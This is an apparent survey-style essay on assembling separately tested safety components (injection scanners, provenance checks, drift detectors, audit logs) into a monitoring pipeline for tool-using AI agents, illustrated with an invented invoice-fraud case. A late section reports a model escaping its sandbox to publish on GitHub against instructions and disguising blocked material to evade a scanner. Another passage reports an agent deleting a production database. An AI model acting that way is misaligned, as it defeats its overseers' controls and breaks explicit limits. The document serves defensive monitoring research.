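# Combining separately tested safety components into one monitoring pipeline for multi-step AI agents

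## What the components do and what their separate tests show

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as an email reader or a payment system. Strangers write much of what an agent reads, and some of its actions are hard to undo, so developers add safety tools. An injection scanner looks for planted instructions in incoming text, a provenance check traces where data came from, a drift detector flags behaviour the operator would not expect, and an audit log keeps a record. These tools often come from different teams, each with its own test results. A *component* here means one of these tools, built and tested separately. A *pipeline* means the components together with the code, ordering, decision rules and people that connect them. How much we can infer about a pipeline from its components' test results depends first on what each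 result measures.

### The agent loop

A reviewer can judge a chatbot's answer to a single question by reading the question and the answer. An agent works in a loop. It reads, plans, calls a tool, reads the result, may store something in memory, and plans again. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical application into eight stages, from the user's first prompt to the final response. Client software finds out which tools are available and sends the model a prompt. The model may draw on documents or memory, and it returns a plan of tool calls. The client carries out those calls and gathers the results. These middle stages can repeat many times before the final response. The client is part of the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools and carries out its actions.

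*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents each step as a triple of the tool, its arguments and the result it returned, sᵢ = ⟨toolᵢ, argsᵢ, resultᵢ⟩. The model's context at step i is everything that came before, including inputs, outputs and the model's own written reasoning. So a sentence in an email opened at step 1 can influence a payment at step 9, or a payment next week if the agent has lasting memory.

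An agent's trajectory is the ordered sequence of inputs, actions and results during a task. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct final answer does not show which evidence supported it, whether the tool calls were justified or how memory shaped the decisions.

### An agent that handles supplier invoices

One invented example will run through all that follows. A company has an agent that deals with supplier invoices. Its tools are `read_email`, `save_note` and `read_notes` (its memory), `look_up_supplier`, `change_bank_details` and `schedule_payment`. A session is one run of the agent on one task. A normal session might go like this, with all details illustrative:

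| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_email` | A packaging supplier's invoice for €4,180, due in 30 days |
| 2 | `look_up_supplier` | The supplier's record; the bank account matches the one on the invoice |
| 3 | `save_note` | A note in memory that the invoice agrees with the record |
| 4 | `schedule_payment` | A confirmation that the payment will go out on the due date |

The agent does not call `change_bank_details` in this session because the account numbers match. When a supplier changes banks, the agent can legitimately call it once an accounts clerk has confirmed the new number by telephone. The obvious danger is that someone other than the supplier emails a new account number.

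### Four components and their tests

An injection scanner guards against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will later read. The scanner, usually a small text classifier, scores each tool result from 0 to 1 before it enters the model's context, and the harness treats any score above a chosen threshold as a likely attack. The usual test is a set of texts, each labeled injected or harmless. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen scanners on tool results from simulated agent tasks. In one task, a bank customer wants a bill paid and a password changed. The password tool returned a short, harmless confirmation, and a scanner called PIGuard gave it a score of 1.00, the maximum.

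A provenance check follows data and pays less attention to suspicious wording. Cai and colleagues call a tool a source if its result may contain text that an attacker controls, and a sink if a call to it may have a security-relevant effect. For the invoice agent, `read_email` is a source, while `change_bank_details` and `schedule_payment` are sinks. The check returns the paths it finds from sources to sinks, so testing it requires runs with labelled data flows. Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled such flows directly, so they built one with 400 scenarios. On it, their tool NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. A real flow can still be harmless, as when the amount in the normal session above travels from an email into a payment.

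A drift detector compares the agent's behaviour with some reference and returns a score or an alert. Within a session, the relevant drift is departure from the assigned task. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) places the start of drift at the step from which the run no longer matches any reference run faithful to the task. For the invoice agent, those references might be past sessions that staff have checked. The output can be coarse. In *Nautilus Compass* (2026), developers present their own detector for coding agents, which sorts each turn into one of three bands (aligned, neutral, deviation).

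Other drift tests look for changes in the statistics of inputs or outputs across many sessions, but they can miss a change in how the agent reaches its decisions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of a credit agent that still approves 73% of applications, but for different reasons than before. All these tests also need a baseline, because a language model's answers to identical prompts vary from run to run. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) examines this variation.

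An audit log records events without judging them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the model's reasoning. The most important test for later use is completeness, meaning that every event that took place has an entry. Developers more often advertise integrity, meaning that nobody can alter the entries unnoticed, but a log can pass an integrity check and still be seriously incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint whose experimenters planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain, a technique that exposes later edits, flagged none of them when it covered the log that the harness kept about itself, whereas a log outside the harness flagged all 28. Heavy traffic can also cause a log to lose entries, so *Separation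 of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether a log stays complete under real load.

### Misses and false alarms

A component that returns verdicts can miss a harmful case or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Many papers report the true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate.

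Liu's results for PIGuard show why a reader needs both. The test set held 432 injected and 585 harmless tool results from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The counts below are calculated from Liu's percentages and rounded to whole numbers, so they may be off by one or two.

| PIGuard's threshold | Injected, flagged | Injected, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
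|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 316 | 116 | 117 | 468 | 27% | 20% |
| Set for 1% false alarms | 9 | 423 | 6 | 579 | 98% | 1% |

At its default threshold, PIGuard interrupts a fifth of harmless results. At a threshold that cuts this to 1%, it misses nearly all the injected results. PIGuard does poorly on this benchmark, and the best scanner in the comparison caught 82.2% of injected results at the same false-alarm rate. But *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a similar pattern. One scanner caught 99.8% of attacks but raised false alarms on 82.4% of harmless prompts, while another kept false alarms to 4.2% but caught only 8% of indirect injections. Either scanner would look good if only its better rate were reported.

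Some tests don't depend on a choice of threshold. The developers of Nautilus Compass report ROC AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. ROC AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator has to choose a threshold and accept the misses and false alarms that result. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) measures ranking quality and deployment decision quality separately.

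The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per result or per task. On another AgentDojo set of 339 harmless results from 97 tasks, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the results. Most tasks produce several results, so 59.8% of the tasks had at least one false alarm, which is enough to stop a task. The per-task rate matters more to the company with the invoice agent, because it wants each session to end with a paid invoice.

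A miss also means something different for each component. The scanner misses when it lets injected text through, the provenance check when it fails to report a flow, and the log when it omits an entry. If the scanner and the provenance check each had a miss rate of 5%, the two rates would measure different failures on different test sets, and nobody could combine them without running both components on the same sessions.

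### Detecting, blocking and recording

A correct verdict does not by itself stop an agent from acting. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) distinguish observation, which produces a record without judgement, from anomaly detection, which produces a score or an alert, and from intervention, which needs the authority to act and a limit on how long acting may take. In the setting Liu describes, a deployment responds to a flag either by dropping the tool result or by stopping the task and asking a human. With the same scanner score, the invoice agent may therefore carry on without the email or wait for a clerk.

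NeuroTaint analyzes the log of a run offline. It could trace a fraudulent payment back to the email behind it, but by then the agent might well have scheduled the payment. Nautilus Compass places its result in the model's context for the current turn, so any correction depends on how the model responds. The company needs a gate to stop the payment, meaning a check that can block an action before it takes effect. A component with an excellent detection record may be useless as a gate if it produces its result too late.

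### What researchers have studied so far

*Beyond Component Testing* is a mapping study, a kind of survey that sorts and counts the publications on a topic. Mirto and colleagues found 4,767 distinct records in five databases and added 49 candidates from citation searches and informal sources. Screening left 262 papers on validating systems that act over several steps, all first made public between January 2019 and March 2026. They sorted these papers by main concern: 105 on behaviour, 61 on safety, 47 on interaction among several agents, 35 on regulation, and 14 on whether a validation result stays valid over time as inputs, tools and memory change. A second reviewer independently sorted all 262 papers and chose the same category for 86.3% of them.

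The study also lists five mismatches between classical software testing and agents. The most relevant to pipelines is what Mirto and colleagues call the decomposition mismatch. Classical testing assumes that evidence about components, along with integration tests over a limited set of interactions, supports claims about the whole system. In agents, they argue, failures often arise from how the planner, memory, tools, users and other agents interact, so the evidence has to cover complete trajectories. They still consider component tests essential for the parts of a system with stable inputs and outputs.

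Mirto and colleagues illustrate their argument with a medical case that they label as constructed. An agent retrieves laboratory results that are 105 minutes old, although the policy allows 60, and drafts advice about medication without alerting clinical staff. The retrieval tool returned well-formed records, the classifier had met its accuracy target on its own test data, and the message read fluently. The case establishes that components can pass while a trajectory fails, but it gives no evidence of how often this happens in practice.

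According to the study's discussion of related work, most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards and do not supply a full stack, meaning one that connects requirements, simulation, evidence from operation and records fit for an audit. This fits the situation of a team that has four good components and no guidance on joining them. However, the study did not count how many papers have this gap.

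The counts also need some care because one person did all the screening and nobody checked a sample of the rejected papers. Of the 14 papers on validity over time, 8 came only from one database, IEEE Xplore. The most important limitation is that Mirto and colleagues counted papers without grading them. Their figures are good evidence that few researchers have made validity over time their main subject, but they don't show whether the methods in those 14 papers work.

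## Stating what the whole pipeline must detect, and why separate passes do not add up to it

A team cannot test for a failure it has not described, so the company with the invoice agent needs to write a requirement for the whole pipeline before choosing components. One such requirement is that no payment goes to an account whose number came only from an unverified email. None of the four components has a specification of that form.

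### A requirement about the whole trajectory

The sentence links a payment to something that happened several steps earlier, so checking it means tracing the account number back to where it entered the system. Let O(a, t) be the set of outside sources that had supplied account number a by step t. If the agent copies the number from an email into a note and later reads the note, the source is still the email. Let V be the set of sources that the company accepts as verified, for example a clerk's telephone confirmation or the supplier's signed contract. The requirement is then:

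For every step t at which the agent schedules a payment to account a, O(a, t) ∩ V ≠ ∅.

In words, the formula requires that at least one verified source supplied the number. This is a little stricter than the English sentence, which forbids only numbers from unverified emails. A language model may swap two digits when it copies a number, producing one that came from no source, and the formula forbids a payment that uses such a number too.

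The supplier record is internal, but it isn't automatically trustworthy, because the agent can write to it with `change_bank_details`. The agent could enter a number from a fraudulent email on Monday, then read it on Friday and treat it as the company's own data. The record should therefore count as verified only if its current number came from a verified source. This requirement applies across sessions, even if the company counts its results session by session.

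A pipeline that blocks every payment would meet the requirement, so the company needs a second one, for instance that a correct invoice with a confirmed account number leads to a payment by the due date.

A check that sees only single actions cannot enforce the requirement about account numbers. Suppose the agent calls `change_bank_details` in two sessions, with the same supplier and the same new number. In one session a clerk has confirmed the number by telephone, and in the other nobody has. A check that receives only the call gets identical input both times, so it must either block an honest supplier's change or let the fraud through. With access to the history, the same check could tell the sessions apart and still run just before the payment. So a gate can enforce a trajectory requirement if its input includes more than the current action.

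### When every step looks safe

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) formally define the problem in *SafetyDrift*. They write an agent's trace as τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that follows it. The function safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true when a single action is judged safe in its immediate context. Safety drift occurs when safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true for every t but the trace as a whole violates a safety property. "Drift" here means something different from what it means for the detector, since the agent may be doing exactly the task it received.

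In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves the material to a working file and sends it through an external email service. Each step has an ordinary reason, but the email the agent sends contains raw customer data.

If "immediate context" included the entire history, a perfect judge would reject the last step, because the leak happens when the email goes out. The definition therefore describes how checks fail when they receive only part of the history. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested such checks on 72 runs, 38 of which they had labelled as violations. An LLM judge that received one action at a time flagged 20 of the 38 violating runs and 13 of the 34 safe ones (counts calculated from their percentages). With the three most recent actions in its prompt,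 it flagged two more violating runs but also three more safe ones.

These results depend on rather coarse labels. A run counted as a violation once the agent had accessed sensitive data and then done something irreversible over the network. The labelling rules did not depend on what an email contained, so an agent that removed all the personal details before sending could still receive the label. All 100 runs in the research and communication category counted as violations. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent would forbid any payment after the agent has read an outside email, which would stop every invoice. The company needs to track the account number itself, because the order of tool calls is a poor substitute. Dhodapkar and Pishori also try to predict violations several steps ahead, which is relevant to the choice of detectors.

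### The wrong payment, component by component

Suppose a fraudster has gained access to the packaging supplier's mailbox and sends the company an invoice. The layout, the amount and the sender's address are all correct, but the bank account belongs to the fraudster. The email contains no instructions for the agent. The agent has a batch of invoices to process today, so it reads all the emails first and goes back to its notes when it is ready to pay.

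| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_email` | An invoice for €4,180 with a new account number |
| 2 | `save_note` | A note with the supplier's name, the amount and the new number |
| 3 | `read_notes` | The text of the note, with nothing about the email |
| 4 | `look_up_supplier` | The supplier's record, which holds the old number |
| 5 | `change_bank_details` | The record, updated with the number from the note |
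| 6 | `schedule_payment` | A confirmation that €4,180 will go out on the due date |

The injection scanner correctly gives the email a low score, because the email contains no planted instructions. A genuine supplier that had changed banks would send the same text with a different account number, so no amount of training on the wording of emails would enable the scanner to determine who owns the account.

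The number loses its provenance label at step 2 because the memory tool stores plain text. The company's provenance check treats the agent's notes as internal data. From step 3 onwards, it therefore finds internal data going into an internal record and reports nothing, which is correct given its input.

Some of the drift detector's reference sessions include a real change of bank. In those sessions a clerk phoned the supplier, but the call was made outside the agent's tools and so does not appear in the sequence of tool calls. The fraudulent session therefore looks the same as an honest one.

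The audit log has six complete and accurate entries. Someone reading them later could match the number in step 5 with the email in step 1 and work out what had happened, but by then the money would probably be gone.

Each component met its own specification, but the payment was still wrong. The scanner had access to the email but not the payment, and the provenance check had access to the payment but lacked the true origin of the number. The log contained all of this information but did not assess it. Like the medical case from Mirto and colleagues, this example is invented and shows only that such a failure is possible.

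### Two proofs about safe parts and unsafe wholes

Two recent theoretical papers prove similar claims in general terms. Both are about what agents can do, so applying them to monitors requires being clear about their assumptions.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents a system as a set A of capabilities, such as querying a database or sending an email. A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in S also gains every capability in T. The closure of A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Given a set F of forbidden capabilities, A is safe if cl(A) contains no member of F.

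The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. The only rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), and f is forbidden.

- With u₁ alone the rule does not apply, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- With u₂ alone it does not apply either, so cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- With both, cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

For instance, u₁ might be reading confidential files, u₂ sending external email, and f leaking a file. The failure requires a rule with at least two conditions joined by "and". If every rule had only one condition, anything the combined system could reach would already be reachable by at least one of its parts alone.

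Spera also gives an exact test for whether individually safe agents are unsafe in combination. The combination is unsafe if and only if the agents' joint capabilities include a minimally unsafe set, which is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe when any one member is removed. The test is quick given a list of all the minimally unsafe sets, but producing that list is computationally hard in general.

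The proof assumes that somebody has correctly identified the capabilities, the rules and the forbidden set, and that a system never loses a capability. Most importantly, "unsafe" means that the system could reach the forbidden capability, whether or not it ever does. The invoice agent can read outside emails and change bank details, which together are enough to misdirect a payment. Spera's model would therefore classify the agent as unsafe, although the company needs both capabilities and only wants to prevent certain uses of them.

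Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, pointing to earlier results in logic programming and to privilege escalation in computer security. The paper's contribution is to apply it to AI agents. In a sample of 900 recorded tool-use trajectories from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that depended on several capabilities at once. So the structure behind the proof is common in practice, but the figure does not measure how often the result is harmful.

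Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider agents that send each other messages. Agent αₖ sends the number k to its partner and stops. Agent βₖ runs a dangerous program if it receives k, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, since αₖ runs no programs and βₖ receives no messages. A pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j.

They then prove that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe. Suppose a pair were safe exactly when both members are on the list. The pair α₁ and β₂ is safe, and so is the pair α₂ and β₁, so all four agents must be on the list. That would make the pair α₁ and β₁ safe, but it is unsafe.

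This proof assumes deterministic agents, each with its own context and its own computer, and a fixed class of dangerous programs. "Safe in isolation" means safe for every starting input when no other agent sends anything. This is a weak test of β₁, because a tester could find the dangerous response by sending it a range of messages. The proof rules out only a list that is exactly right. A more cautious list could admit only agents that never run a dangerous program, whatever messages they receive. No pair of agents from that list would run such a program directly, but the list would reject some safe pairs.

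But Franco and Gershenson describe another failure that even this cautious list would not prevent. One agent runs a harmless program and sends the output to a second agent, which runs another harmless program on it. Together the two programs compute exactly what a dangerous program would. If each agent has its own monitor, each monitor has access to only half of the computation, so both would allow it, even if both could recognize the dangerous program perfectly. A monitor that read both agents' contexts would have the information it needs but would still have to recognize the danger.

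### An experiment on harness updates

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for failures of this kind in running agents. Some harnesses update themselves from experience by adding memories, rewriting prompts, saving reusable procedures or creating tools. They asked whether two updates that are harmless separately can cause harm together. In their introductory example, one update adds Bob to an authorized group, and another adds a bank account to the list the group can use. Bob can reach the account only if the harness has both updates.

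The agents all used the same language model, Qwen3-32B, and existing methods for self-improving agents produced the updates. No attacker was involved. For each user request, the researchers took two updates to different parts of the harness and ran four configurations:

- 00, with neither update
- 10, with only one of the updates
- 01, with only the other
- 11, with both

A pair of updates was eligible only if 00 was safe and if 10 and 01 were both safe and still did the user's task. This rule excluded updates that were harmful or useless on their own. The researchers counted a failure if 11 produced a violation that was absent from the other three configurations, and if they could see from the record of the run that it depended on both updates. They finalized the set of pairs before looking at the results for 11.

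They also built a monitor to catch these failures while the agent runs. The last two columns give its results.

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible pairs | Unsafe only together | Failures left with the monitor | Actions the monitor checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 (1.3%) | 33.6% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 | 20.1% |
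| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 (0.1%) | 24.6% |

Zhang and colleagues then tested sets of three updates, which required eight configurations each. A set was eligible only if all seven smaller configurations were safe and useful. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 eligible sets were unsafe only when all three updates were present, as were 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench. Testing every pair would have missed all 18 failures. Agent-SafetyBench produced only nine eligible sets, so Zhang and colleagues left it out.

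The failures are real, but the rates depend heavily on how the researchers set up each benchmark. The 600 AgentDojo pairs came from 60 variants of one banking task (a refund calculation) and a pool of eleven updates, so the 22 failures are far from independent. Eleven eligible pairs are too few to estimate a rate. Zhang and colleagues say they were not trying to measure how common these failures are in deployed systems, and neither 14% nor 1.5% is a reliable estimate for a company's own agent.

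The number of combinations to test grows quickly. If three parts of a harness have ten possible states each, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 sets of three across different parts. One more state in any part adds 120 combinations. The monitor avoids testing them all by keeping a graph of interactions. Each node is a particular version of a memory, prompt, procedure or tool. A link joins two or more nodes from different parts of the harness, either because they have acted together before or because a smaller language model flags an interaction between them as plausible. When every node in a link is active in the same decision, the monitor runs a safety check before the action takes effect.

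Checking every action instead would have left one failure on AgentDojo and none on the other two benchmarks, but it added 80 to 140 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 33 seconds for the graph monitor. The study also compared SHE, which retests the whole harness after each update. SHE left six failures on AgentDojo, one on Agent-SafetyBench and five on Agent Security Bench. Testing the assembled harness before use can still miss an interaction if no test run activates it.

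The monitor had a large advantage because its safety check used the same criterion that the benchmark used to define a violation. The low failure rates are good evidence that the graph triggered checks at the right moments, but they are little evidence of how well a check would detect harm that nobody had defined. At the invoice company, somebody would have to write that criterion, and it would look much like the requirement about account numbers.

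### What carries over to monitors

None of this work studies combinations of safety components. This gap matters because a new capability expands what an agent can do, while a gate restricts it. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is also safe. If a gate were one of the capabilities in a safe set, the system would have to remain safe after someone removed the gate, which is not always true. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to a pipeline with gates, and it gives no reason to think that adding a monitor makes an agent more dangerous.

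One point that does carry over is that even if every component meets its specification, it does not follow that the pipeline meets its requirement without a further premise about how the components fit together. The invoice failure is already a counterexample, and it does not depend on Spera's theorem.

The divided computation in *Pandora's Toolbox* is the closest match. The company has only one agent, but its monitors have separate views of what the agent does, just as the monitors of two agents would. Better classifiers would not solve this, because the email that the scanner checks does not contain the payment.

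The four-configuration design from the harness study also works well here. Suppose the invoice pipeline originally kept provenance labels on notes and treated any unlabelled note as untrusted. The company then considers two updates. Update A speeds up the memory tool by storing notes as plain text. Update B reduces false alarms by treating unlabelled notes as internal data.

| Configuration | Notes keep their labels | Unlabelled notes count as | Fraudulent number |
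|---|---|---|---|
| 00, neither update | Yes | Untrusted | Flagged |
| 10, update A only | No | Untrusted | Flagged |
| 01, update B only | Yes | Internal | Flagged |
| 11, both updates | No | Internal | Missed |

Two teams could each test one update, find that the pipeline still catches the fraud, and approve that update. This is how the company could have ended up with the pipeline that made the wrong payment.

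The order of the parts can also matter. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had the same four AI agents, each with a different role, decide on the same synthetic credit applications one after another, in all 24 possible orders. With small models, approval rates ranged from 67% to above 95% depending on the order. This variation arose because later agents read what earlier agents had written, and it disappeared when the agents voted independently. Order would not affect an injection scanner that scores an email without access to any other verdict, but it might affect an LLM judge that reads the scanner's verdict before giving its own.

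### Contracts between components

Software engineers have a standard way to handle this problem, called assume-guarantee reasoning, and Spera cites work on it going back to 1983. Each component has a contract made up of an assumption about what it needs from its surroundings and a guarantee of what it provides if it gets that. To combine components, a team has to show that something in the system satisfies every assumption and that the guarantees together imply the requirement for the whole.

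The method works well on the agents from *Pandora's Toolbox*. The contract for β₁ would say that it is safe as long as it never receives the number 1. Agent α₂ can guarantee this but α₁ cannot, so the team would accept α₂ with β₁ and reject α₁ with β₁ before running either pair. The team could not draw this distinction from any list of approved agents.

Here are contracts for the invoice pipeline as it stood when it made the wrong payment:

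| Part | Needs | Provides |
|---|---|---|
| Injection scanner | The full text of each tool result | A score for planted instructions |
| Memory tools | Nothing | The text of each note as the agent saved it |
| Provenance check | A correct label on all data, including notes | Paths from outside sources to payment tools |
| Drift detector | Reference sessions whose tool calls differ from those in a fraud | A score for unusual sequences |
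| Audit log | Notice of every event | A complete record |

Comparing the rows shows two needs that nothing in the pipeline meets. The provenance check needs labels on notes, but the memory tools return plain text. The drift detector needs honest sessions to look different from fraudulent ones, but the clerk's telephone call that would distinguish them never appears among the tool calls. A team could find both problems on paper before running any tests.

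Nothing in the table's right-hand column concerns whether an account number is correct, and better labels would not fix that. If the memory tools kept their labels, the provenance check would report a path from the email to the payment, but it would also report one in a normal session, for the amount. The company needs another component to check the account number itself.

One solution combines a form with a gate on `schedule_payment`. A clerk confirms each account number by telephone before entering it on the form. The gate compares the number in the supplier's record, digit by digit, with the numbers on the form and blocks the payment if there is no match. If a payment goes ahead, its account number must therefore be on the form, which means a clerk confirmed it. A clerk's confirmation is a verified source, so O(a, t) ∩ V is not empty and the requirement is met.

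This argument depends on three assumptions. The clerk must call a telephone number from the original contract, because a fraudster can put a false one on the invoice. The agent must have no way to write to the form, and every payment must pass through the gate. Staff can check these assumptions because they concern the company's software and office procedures. The argument does not depend on how the language model behaves, which nobody could guarantee. The provenance check is still useful for fields that have no confirmation form, such as a changed delivery address.

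Spera argues that assume-guarantee reasoning addresses a different problem. It verifies a fixed combination against a property specified in advance, whereas Spera's framework covers everything that a growing set of capabilities could reach. This objection is fair for an agent that acquires new tools as it works, but weaker for an invoice agent with six tools, where the company can require a contract for each new tool and repeat the comparison. Spera also notes, correctly, that no component in the counterexample violates its guarantee, but neither component's contract included an assumption. If the contract for u₁ had included "no other part provides u₂", the combination would have failed the check. The proof therefore shows that separate passes can't simply be added up, but it doesn't rule out composition under checked conditions.

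A more serious limitation for monitoring is that many components cannot be guaranteed to work. Testing a scanner gives only its miss rate on a particular test set. Miss rates do not combine as guarantees do, because the combined rate depends on whether the components miss the same cases. Contracts work best for the deterministic parts of the pipeline, such as labels, logs and gates, so the company should base as much of its argument on those parts as it can.

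### A long-running model at OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a case from practice. OpenAI had given some staff limited access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused its use.

The post describes two incidents. In one, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results on GitHub. In the other, a scanner blocked part of what the model was attempting, so the model disguised the blocked material and openly wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look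 acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

The scanner incident supports this conclusion better than the GitHub incident. Publishing on GitHub broke an explicit instruction, so a check given only the instruction and that action could have caught it. In the scanner incident, each later step passed the check that was supposed to stop it, and only someone who knew about the earlier block could tell what those steps were for.

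Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The company tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that its reviewers judged all the misses low severity. At the time of the post, several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious circumvention.

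This is useful evidence that a trajectory failure happened in a real system, but weak evidence about how well the new monitor works. OpenAI gives no counts of what the monitor caught or missed. It notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same unwanted action in each replay, so the safeguards may not be the reason a replay went without incident. The company also changed the model's training and the monitoring together, which makes it hard to credit either one for the lack of trouble in the weeks that followed. The low-severity label is also debatable in one case, where the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

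The OpenAI model also left much clearer evidence than the invoice agent would. It met a block, changed its approach and explained why, which a monitor that looks for attempts to get around restrictions could detect. In the fraudulent invoice session, the agent never meets a block or tries to evade one. It copies a false number from an email to a note to a payment, and a monitor could read the entire trajectory for signs of evasion and find none.

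## Choosing the detectors and knowing what each assumes

Other detectors might catch the fraudulent invoice, but only if they receive the right input and their developers' assumptions hold at the company. Injection scanners, provenance checks and drift detectors differ widely in what input they need and what they assume.

### Injection scanners

There are three common ways to build an injection scanner. A pattern rule searches text for fixed phrases or regular expressions, which describe a class of strings such as any nine-digit number. A classifier trained on labelled examples returns a score. An LLM judge receives the text and written instructions about what counts as an attack, and returns a verdict.

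*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) classifies safeguards by how precisely the policy is defined and how firmly the mechanism enforces it. A regular expression for social security numbers does well on both, because the policy has an exact form and the same text always produces the same result. Hateful speech has no exact definition, so developers rely on a trained model, which isn't guaranteed to work. Planted instructions are closer to hateful speech, since no list of phrases covers every way of telling an agent to do something. The invoice company can still use rules for things that have an exact form, such as a rule that flags every email whose account number differs from the supplier's record. That rule would have flagged the fraudulent invoice, but it would also flag every supplier that legitimately changed banks.

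Baracaldo calls the weakest approach "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which developers write a policy into a model's prompt and hope the model complies. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An LLM judge has some of the same weakness, because its policy is also text in a prompt and it has to read the suspicious material too. A gate that acts deterministically on the judge's verdict does not make the verdict more reliable.

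Liu reported 82.2% for the best scanner on simulated tool results from AgentDojo. Real invoices differ from these in length, format and language, and each difference can change both error rates.

A classifier accepts only a limited amount of text at once. If the software silently drops the rest of a long email (truncation), the classifier may return a low score for a document it has only partly scanned. The harness should treat the missing part as unscanned. The usual remedy is chunking, which means splitting the text into overlapping pieces and scoring each one. But each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, if a scanner flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors on different pieces are independent, a harmless contract of 20 pieces has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Splitting can also separate an instruction from the context that makes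 it recognizable. The company should therefore set its threshold using whole documents, split exactly as they will be in use.

Test results in English are poor evidence of how well a detector works on a Polish invoice, so somebody has to measure misses and false alarms in each language suppliers use. For PDF attachments, the scanner should receive the same extracted text as the model.

An LLM judge may handle unfamiliar formats better, but it is slow. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's tests, a judge that assessed one action at a time took 588 milliseconds per step, while a keyword rule took less than 0.01 milliseconds. A related design, the sanitizer, removes suspicious text from a tool result before the agent reads it. The one in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) used 2.67 times as many output tokens (units of text a model produces) as an undefended agent. A sanitizer that rewrites an invoice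 could also change a digit in the amount, so the company should keep the original and take payment amounts from it.

### Following labels from source to sink

A provenance check has three jobs. It attaches a label to data at the source, carries the label through every operation on that data, and compares the label with a policy when the data reaches a sink. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules formally. In the simplest version, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When an operation combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔:

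T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

One untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted. A confidentiality label can instead be the set of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

Labels are hard to carry forward accurately through a language model because nobody can reliably say which words in its context shaped its next output. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace which inputs went into a result. The cautious rule for a model is to give its output the join of the labels on everything in the context. The harness then checks a policy before each tool call, typically allowing a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.

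This would be too strict for the invoice agent. `read_email` brings untrusted text into the context at step 1, so everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks `schedule_payment` in the honest session as well as the fraudulent one. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Policy checks stopped every attack on a basic agent but cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%.

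### FIDES

Their own design, FIDES, keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. When a tool returns a value that would make the context less trusted, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can still write a tool call that uses the variable, and the harness fills in the value just before the call. The decision to make the call stays trusted even if an argument is not, so a policy can treat each argument separately. For `schedule_payment`, the company could accept an untrusted amount but require a trusted account number.

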